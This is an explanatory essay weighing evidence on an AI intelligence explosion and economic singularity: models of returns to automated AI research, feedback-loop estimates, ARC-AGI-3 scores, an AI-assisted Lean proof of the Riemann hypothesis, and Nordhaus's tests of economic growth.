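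The answer can depend on which field AI research is compared to. Besides chess, Forethought reports central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Automating AI research would give a burst of progress that slows down if the research is like chess programming, but progress would accelerate quickly if it is like writing logic solvers. Language models are the closest match, since they would probably do the research, and theirs is the only estimate in the table whose whole range lies above 1. But a single estimate is weak evidence, especially since it comes from a period when researchers had more hardware every year.

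The count of researchers matters at least as much. The table shows r for three measures of research effort that Tadepalli discusses, assuming efficiency grows 3× a year.

| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 1.23× | 5.3 |
| Staff at OpenAI | 2.3× | 1.3 |
| Staff and experiment compute combined | 3.2× | 0.96 |

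All three rows use the same efficiency data. A large staff increase makes r smaller, because it means the company needed many more people to keep the same pace. Counting only OpenAI's staff ignores ideas that its researchers took from published work, while counting everyone includes many people who have never worked on a leading model. Headcounts also can't show whether the average new employee is as good as earlier ones.

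Forethought starts from estimates of r a little above 1 and makes three adjustments. Methods such as fine-tuning and better surrounding software multiply the gains from training, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, could plausibly double it again, giving the range of 1 to 4. The third adjustment lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because past research benefited from fast-growing hardware. This reduction is well founded, since part of the historical gain in efficiency appeared only because training runs grew. The two upward adjustments are guesses, as Forethought largely admits.

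The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because any fixed set of chips has a physical limit to what it can do, and r falls to zero at that limit. Forethought argues that the first fully automated researchers would probably be far from it, because developers will train them with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood.

### More tasks and cheaper tasks

Tadepalli treats research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. He does this because a single measure of research effort implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which he thinks is absurd. For example, no number of first-year computing students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

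AI can then become more capable or more efficient. Its capability is the share of tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, so a model that writes better code with the same compute has become more efficient, not more capable.

Efficiency alone cannot sustain an explosion, because the tasks left to people hold up everything else. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can go at most

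1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times as fast as it would with people alone. Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If σ is 0, every task is needed in a fixed proportion. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from a model of the whole economy.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up if σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up if σ = 0.61 |
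|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 130,000× |

The middle column applies the rule that limited the researcher with a perfect coding assistant to a twofold gain. The last column shows how much that limit loosens if a laboratory can partly work around its slowest tasks.

Greater capability alone would not keep research accelerating either, because it does not add AI labour. Suppose a company's chips can do the work of a thousand researchers. If AI learns the remaining tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same amount of labour over more tasks. As ideas get harder to find, a fixed workforce makes slower progress.

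An explosion therefore needs two returns above 1. The efficiency return is like r in the simpler model. Tadepalli pools four estimates to get efficiency growth of 0.92 a year in logarithms, or about 2.5×, and divides it by staff growth of 0.86:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The capability return takes more steps. METR's 50% time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that to better software. To turn longer horizons into a share of tasks, he assumes that the share of research time spent on tasks longer than T falls as T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon then lets AI take over 60% of the work still left to people. The result is

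(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before he rounds the inputs.

Both returns exceed 1, but the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of them from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, only efficiency in 7% and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and it assumes that the model is right. He says it is not the probability of an explosion.

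The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing staff growth would remove 11%, and knowing all the inputs except efficiency would together remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

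The central efficiency return is so close to 1 partly because of how Tadepalli weights his sources. Half the weight goes to a return of 1.36, based on the falling cost of running models. A sixth goes to an estimate of 0.1, which leaves out gains that appear only at large scale. Lowering the combined figure by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model. Tadepalli also notes that the growth rates for efficiency and staff come from different years. The calculation can't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

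The high estimate of the capability return is uncertain. The exponent of 1.31 comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, only 15 of which take people more than four hours. METR chose the tasks for testing, so their lengths may not reflect how researchers spend their time. As a check, Tadepalli also estimated the exponent from a study of software developers (1.87) and a set of tasks from 44 occupations (1.34), but neither covers AI research.

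Tadepalli's inputs imply that the work left to people shrinks by about 70% in six months. Anthropic's internal estimate that Claude went from leading under 1% of the company's research to leading 26% implies a fall of about 25%. Using that slower pace with Tadepalli's other inputs would reduce the capability return to about 0.8. The comparison is crude, because a company may not hand over a task as soon as AI can do it, and six months is a short period. But it does show that progress on capability could also be too slow to keep AI research accelerating.

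Tadepalli's model may also underestimate how much AI systems that surpass the best human researchers would speed up progress. In the model, AI never takes over every task, and superhuman judgement about which research to pursue only increases efficiency on one task.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback that already exists, with people still involved, is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiply three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

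(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3× a year. For the third they use the ECI, on which models gain about 6.5 points when effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). Gaining one point therefore takes about 15% more efficiency, which in turn takes about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least that much.

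The gain so far looks smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. Even the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview would be only 9% per point if spread over those 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely overstated.

The table repeats their calculation for other gains in researchers' speed over the same 16 points. It gives the strength of the loop, s, which is the product of the three elasticities. The last column uses Greenblatt's rule to account for limited compute, raising the gain in researchers' speed to the power 0.55.

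| Gain in researchers' speed | s, if only researchers matter | s, if compute matters too |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 2.8× | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 12× | 1.01 | 0.56 |

Only the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff reported in October 2026 reaches the threshold, and only if compute doesn't matter. Those staff were using a newer model than Opus 4.8, so their gain covers more than 16 points, which implies a weaker loop than the table shows.

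The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic, arguing that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That puts s between 0.1 and 0.2 on Cunningham and colleagues' scale. In the last column of the table, those values correspond to AI making researchers about 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast, which is close to what technical workers told METR about the value of their work in early 2026. By that comparison, his estimate is within the range of the evidence, near the lower end.

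Naam also points to how much supervision AI still needs. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. If a project needed 20 such tasks in a row and any failure ruined it, the models would finish it about 5% of the time. Anthropic reported that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely by itself. Naam expects AI will eventually be able to improve itself without people, but he thinks returns would still diminish unless a major conceptual breakthrough occurs.

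This is stronger evidence about whether agents can work autonomously than about whether they can accelerate research, since supervised agents can still speed it up. Agents can also check their work and try again, so failures don't necessarily add up as they do in the example.

METR's November report on Anthropic gives another way to estimate the loop's strength, because even a loop below the threshold speeds up progress. Suppose each unit of progress leads to s more units. The total is

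1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

A loop with s at 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress, and one with s at 0.8 makes it five times as fast. Neither accelerates without limit, and both speed-ups require staff and compute to keep growing as before. METR's best guesses imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would put s at 0.4. Naam's range would raise the pace by only 11–25%, so METR's finding counts against his estimate unless the true speed-up was near the bottom of METR's range.

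This inference is rough, however. When research effort jumps, progress speeds up at first and then slows again as ideas get harder to find, so Anthropic's present pace overstates the strength of the loop if the company is in that early phase. The pace understates the loop's strength if newly built tools have not yet had their full effect.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to strengthen, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An average since early 2025 can therefore be well below the current value.

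Much of the disagreement between Cunningham and colleagues and Forethought comes from measuring different stages of automation. Today a more efficient model raises research effort only a little, because people still do much of the work. If AI did all of it on fixed hardware, 10% more efficiency would mean 10% more research effort, and the product of the elasticities would equal r, which is about 1 on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. A weak feedback loop in 2026 is therefore good evidence that no explosion was under way then, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation.

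### Experiments and slow tasks

A larger workforce of AI researchers still needs chips to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than final training runs.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers can make up for scarce compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from how the mix of staff and compute changed with relative prices. An elasticity above 1 means that plentiful researchers can largely replace chips, while 0 means that research needs both in a fixed ratio, so adding researchers alone achieves nothing. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but −0.10, which is zero within the margin of error, when they counted only experiments near the size of a leading model. Cunningham and colleagues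 call the results inconclusive because they support opposite conclusions.

A central question is therefore whether small experiments are good enough. If they are, better software means each test needs less compute, so the same hardware can run more and more of them. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and concentrate on methods that need little training. But if only full-scale tests are informative, a company that uses better software to train stronger models on the same chips gets no more tests than before. The Transformer's advantage grows at larger scales, which suggests that small tests can badly underestimate an important invention.

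Greenblatt's rule lies between these extremes. If the supply of experiments stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Acceleration then requires 0.55 × r > 1, so r has to exceed 1.8 instead of 1. Most of the estimates above are below that. If efficiency gains reduce the compute needed per experiment in the same proportion, the threshold returns to 1.

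Better AI also brings in revenue, which companies can spend on more chips and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller model but expect it to work more slowly than software research. Forethought holds hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software, and considers an explosion more likely when hardware can grow too.

The rule that the slowest task limits the whole applies to algorithms too. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one part to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, total efficiency roughly doubles and then stops rising. Some parts also have low ceilings. Code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.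 Early on, a growth spurt would look the same as an explosion. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

### The time each round takes

The equation for dA/dt treats improvement as continuous, but a new model has to be designed and trained before it can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that, with this delay, ability can become infinite at a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a year, however much each one improves.

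Growth can still be faster than exponential without this. Suppose each new generation takes three months, and the first four are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as capable as their predecessors. Ability then grows about a thousandfold in the first year and, if the pattern continues, 67-millionfold in the second. Like Kurzweil's double exponential, this growth stays finite at every date, so it would be an intelligence explosion without a mathematical singularity.

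Long training runs may not prevent an intelligence explosion. Forethought suggests developers could divide the gains from better software between stronger models and shorter training. With a 30-fold gain in efficiency, for example, they could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Developers could repeat this until shortening runs further was no longer useful. After that, each generation would have to improve on the last by a larger factor than before for progress to keep accelerating.

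## Do these measures track the kind of intelligence a singularity needs?

Every model of self-improving AI starts from some measured gain, such as a higher score, a longer time horizon or a cheaper training run. An old objection is that such gains need not lead towards general intelligence, however large they become. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onward, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that early successes lie on a continuous path to human-level intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A graph of the monkey's height would rise steadily, but the height of the tree limits the climb, and better climbing doesn't help anyone build a rocket.

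In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists this among four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. Another is the belief that whatever people find hard must be hard for machines too. Mitchell also warns that names can mislead. A high score on a test called "reading comprehension" shows only that a program can answer that test's questions.

Dreyfus's record is mixed. In 1965 he wrote dismissively about chess programs, and two years later one called Mac Hack beat him. But he also argued that programs built on explicit rules would not acquire common sense, and decades of work on such programs supported this. Systems that learn from examples eventually did better. Mitchell set no dates. Her point about uneven difficulty still holds, since the leading models of late 2026 can do research-level mathematics but did not meet the standard that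 Epoch AI expects of an employee. Her broader message, that AI would take longer than its enthusiasts expected, has held up poorly in programming and mathematics.

The fallacy is hard to test on its own because progress so far doesn't show how far the same approach can go, so a critic has to say what the approach is missing.

### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, says that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text, he argues, whereas a child learns how the physical world behaves by watching it and acting in it. He has also argued that their errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

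(1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, the formula gives 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Like Naam's example of 20 tasks in a row, it leaves out a model's ability to correct its mistakes, so it fails as a general limit. LeCun was also wrong about a more specific claim. He said in a 2022 interview that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but later models answered such questions easily. His main claim is still unresolved. Its defenders can point to weak performance on physical work. The best reply is that leading models now also learn from images and from attempting tasks, so they are no longer the pure text predictors he criticised.

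Gary Marcus thinks the missing quality is reliability. He has long argued that neural networks need explicit, symbolic models of the world before people can depend on them. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was wrong about the pace of progress, which later sped up. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours and writing long programs without bugs. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. Three days later, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he thought GPT-6 Astra might satisfy one or two, still short of the eight Brundage needs to win.

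François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave the most testable version of this objection. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. If one person learns a card game in ten hands and another needs ten thousand to reach the same standard, they are equally skilled, but the first is a much better learner. With enough training data, a company can build a system that is skilled at almost any single task. An intelligence explosion would need more than that, because research consists largely of tasks that nobody has practised.

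### ARC-AGI, a test built around the objection

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI test to measure how efficiently a test-taker learns. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes the test's three versions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In the first, each puzzle has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another. The test-taker works out the rule from a few example pairs, then applies it to a new grid. The second version keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning. The third replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player must work out the rules and the aim without instructions.

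| Version | Released | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 30 seconds per puzzle | About 20% in the 2020 contest, 53.5% in the 2024 contest, 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About five minutes per puzzle | 24% for the winner of the 2025 contest, which limited compute |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At least two people in ten finished each game | 0.5% in March 2026, 62.7% or 99.9% in September |

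The foundation says people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't mean a typical person can. It tried each game on ten members of the public and considered the game for inclusion if at least two of them finished every level.

On the first version, scores stayed low for years while language models grew enormously. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches scored below 20% until 2024. Even in 2026, language models that don't reason before answering still did poorly on it, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet was right that making models bigger would not be enough. He also said that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents this remark as a criticism of the industry's focus on language models. That criticism looks wrong, because the reasoning models that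 raised the scores are language models with further training.

When o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether the result showed intelligence in o3 or a weakness in the test. There is good reason to suspect a weakness. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model used ARC-AGI's standard numbering of colours, though the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones were no longer really new.

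ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to prepare for. It also measures learning more directly, by counting the player's actions:

score for a level = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions that a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI used. An AI that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. A total of 62.7% could mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more actions than people, or that it matched them on some levels and failed on others.

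### Two results for one model

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard set-up and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed.

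The choice greatly affects scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting, far above its best score without the adapter. OpenAI had found the same effect earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

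The right figure for comparing models is 62.7%, which Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) lists alongside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person doesn't forget everything except written notes after each move. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard set-up.

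With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions, but this proved wrong within six months. People are still much cheaper, though. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid a person less than $18 to attempt and finish one.

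The result refutes the claim that systems built on language models cannot learn unfamiliar closed tasks from a few tries. It doesn't fully meet Chollet's definition, which also accounts for the practice a system has had before the test. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, which would make a new game largely familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a small example of preparation distorting scores. With software that researchers had tailored to a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Such narrow preparation carried over so poorly that it probably doesn't explain a near-perfect score across 55 private games. Broad training on game-playing could explain part of that score, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough for outsiders to tell.

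The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize calls the model a step change but doesn't claim it is AGI. Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet moved his AGI forecast earlier and said progress had been twice as fast as he expected.

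### Research mathematics

Research mathematics avoids one weakness of benchmarks, because a model can't memorise the answer to an unsolved problem, but claims about AI's results there can still be exaggerated. In November 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions online, as Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* recounts. Another company's model did prove a conjecture of Erdős's, but only the easier version of it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, said this proof was not an example of AI independently solving a truly hard or important problem.

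Much stronger results followed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* lists OpenAI's May 2026 solution of a fairly well-known Erdős conjecture, its September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and 706 results it released together a month later. Many people find the Navier–Stokes result credible, but it had no formal recognition by late November, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Critics also accuse OpenAI of using other mathematicians' unpublished work, which it denies.

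On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is a claim about where a particular function equals zero, which helps describe how the prime numbers are distributed. In August, Howlett had reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made progress only on a related problem.

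Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem matched the accepted statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiled and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also verified an extension to a wider family of functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

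The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but mathematicians do not yet understand it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by early December no journal had published a complete account that people could read, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* repeats the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł's complaint that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?"

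It is much harder to dismiss than the claims of 2025. In March, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI reports that he had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but makes two objections. First, Claude did not do it alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge's account partly supports this. He chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Second, the work depended on Lean and its huge library of existing mathematics, and fields such as medicine or business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's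 victory at chess, which led to little outside chess. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on formal checks would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

The strongest reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the methods should extend to anything with a definite test, which unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. If he is right, an intelligence explosion doesn't require general intelligence, because the machine in Good's argument has to excel at designing machines but could be bad at other tasks.

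Only some parts of AI research have a definite test. It is easy to check whether new code runs faster, but there is no test for which questions are worth asking, and METR found that agents do much worse on problems that require strategic judgement. The Riemann proof makes large gains in the testable parts of AI research more likely, but it is weak evidence about the rest.

### Ability without runaway progress

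Some critics accept that AI may become extremely capable but doubt that this will lead to a singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives several reasons. Speed isn't enough, because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Being good at a task is also different from being good at getting better at it. And returns may diminish. Suppose one generation of machines is 10% better than the last, the next 5% better, the next 2.5% and so on. Ability would keep improving but never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

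Walsh gave no date for the singularity, so his argument can't be tested against one. His distinction between doing a task and improving at it is weaker now that AI does some of the work of building AI, under human direction. He may still be right about diminishing returns, because estimates of the returns to AI research fall both above and below the level needed for progress to accelerate. The best reply is that AI could still improve enormously before diminishing returns stalled its progress.

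Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because better AI methods must first become useful products and organisations must then change how they work to use them. Each stage limits how fast this can happen. Much practical knowledge isn't written down, so people and machines can gain it only through experience, and some experiments can't be hurried. If a model designed a perfect drug in an afternoon, people would still have to wait for the results of clinical trials.

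Computers could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day because mathematics needs no experiments, but the Clay Institute's rules would still require at least two years between publication and any award, as well as general acceptance by mathematicians.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main forecast covers decades, so evidence from late 2026 can't confirm or refute it. The strongest objection to it is that AI companies escape many of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. These companies can use a new model in their own research before they sell it, most of their experiments run on computers, and their staff already know how to work with AI. Their research could therefore accelerate while hospitals and law firms changed slowly, at least until the companies needed more chips, power stations or paying customers.

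## Does the economy show signs of a singularity?

If machines could replace workers outside AI companies too, output, wages and prices would all change. At present, labour limits growth. A country that doubles its machines doesn't double its output, because it has no more people to run them. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines would double output, and growth would speed up because some of the extra output could pay for more and better machines.

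Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, sets the threshold for a singularity at 20%. At 20% growth, output doubles in under four years, while at the current rate of about 3% it takes more than 23.

### Why cheap computing is not enough

Nordhaus's series shows that computing has become trillions of times cheaper, but he argues that this need not make the economy grow faster. Food and most other goods still take labour, energy and materials to make. Whether growth speeds up depends on how readily people switch to computing as its price falls.

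Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing gets 1% cheaper relative to other things, people use about σ% more of it relative to those things. As computing gets cheaper, its share of spending grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1. If the share keeps shrinking, further improvements eventually make almost no difference to the economy.

The ratio of spending on computing to all other spending grows each year by about

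(σ − 1) × (yearly fall in the relative price of computing)

In Nordhaus's example, σ is 1.25 and the price falls 10% a year, so the ratio grows 2.5% a year. Information equipment made up about 2.0% of American consumer spending in 2000. The formula predicts 2.6% a decade later, almost exactly the actual share. But that shift adds only about 0.06 percentage points to the growth of total consumption.

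The same logic applies to production. Suppose firms make everything with labour and information capital, meaning computers and software. Then

growth of output = α(a + k) + (1 − α)n

where a is the yearly improvement in information capital, k is the growth in its quantity, n is the growth of the workforce and α is the share of income that goes to capital. If σ is above 1, α rises towards 1 and labour stops holding growth back. Since output also pays for new capital, growth then accelerates.

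Nordhaus simulated this with a constant workforce, capital that improves 10% a year and σ at 1.25. Growth changes little for decades, then rises beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, yet by year 80 their wages are growing 200% a year, because even a tiny share of such a large output is a lot.

The economist Robin Hanson observes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth in the simulation accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. Machines only have to replace workers; they don't have to improve themselves, as they do in the loop Good described. In the long run the growth rate rises exponentially, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, so output stays finite at every date.

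### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for seven signs in American data, one in what consumers buy and six in how firms produce.

| Sign | Why a singularity would cause it | What he found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods that get cheaper fast | Fast-improving industries take over consumption | In 89 categories from 1929 to 2012, such goods tended to lose share slightly | Negative |
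| Productivity growth rises | Output accelerates | 1.3% a year on average from 1949 to 2014, drifting down | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines replace workers | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | Cheap information capital displaces other kinds | Down 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
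| Capital grows much faster than output | Firms pile up fast-improving machines | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | The economy comes to run on information | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% to 6.4% from 1960 to 2012, and information equipment from 1.8% to 3.7% | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | Workers get a small share of a fast-growing output | 2.6% a year in the 1990s, 1.5% afterwards | Negative |

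Productivity here means multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain.

Nordhaus estimated when a singularity would arrive by extending the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the American economy would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock. It would need to double three times from its 2012 share of about 10%, and the last doubling took about 46 years, by the figures in the table.

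Both dates are based on the assumption that future machines will replace people no better than past computers did. In the simulation, capital improves about a thousandfold before growth takes off. Real computing had improved far more than that by 2015 without causing such a takeoff, probably because computers could replace people at only a limited range of tasks. Trends from 1948 to 2013 therefore mostly reflect how well those machines substituted for labour. If AI is a much closer substitute, σ is higher than in the past and the old trends predict the date poorly.

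Nordhaus also considered whether a boom could be missing from official statistics because they leave out free online services. He estimated the unmeasured value of Americans' personal time on the internet at about $135 billion in 2015, or 0.7% of GDP. Counting it would have raised productivity growth since 1995 by only 0.04 percentage points a year. The same question applies to free chatbots today, but their unmeasured value would have to be far larger to amount to a boom.

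In the journal version, Nordhaus (2021) replaced the tests of wages and capital-goods prices with tests of how easily capital can replace labour and how much productivity growth the statistics miss. He still concluded that an economic singularity is not near.

### The same tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats three of the published tests every month and follows 12 series in all. On 1 July 2026, the lab rated two of the series as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall.

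A strong rating is easier to get than it sounds, because a series can earn one just by rising at its old pace. For each series, the lab simulates how it might have behaved after 2019 if its earlier trend had gone flat in 2010. A recent value above 95% of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% as mild. The lab says that both series rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue their historical upward trends.

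One series the lab added tests for a loop of machines building machines by estimating the share of spending on electronics that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. The share would be 100% if making electronics took no human labour, and so far it is flat or falling slightly. The lab also watches interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless they earn a high return. Rates are somewhat high but within their historical range.

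The lab left out Nordhaus's ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall. Companies may build data centres long before they get much output from them, which would raise the ratio. But once machines drive growth, each unit of capital should produce more, which would lower the ratio. If the lab is right, one of Nordhaus's five negative results was not evidence against a singularity.

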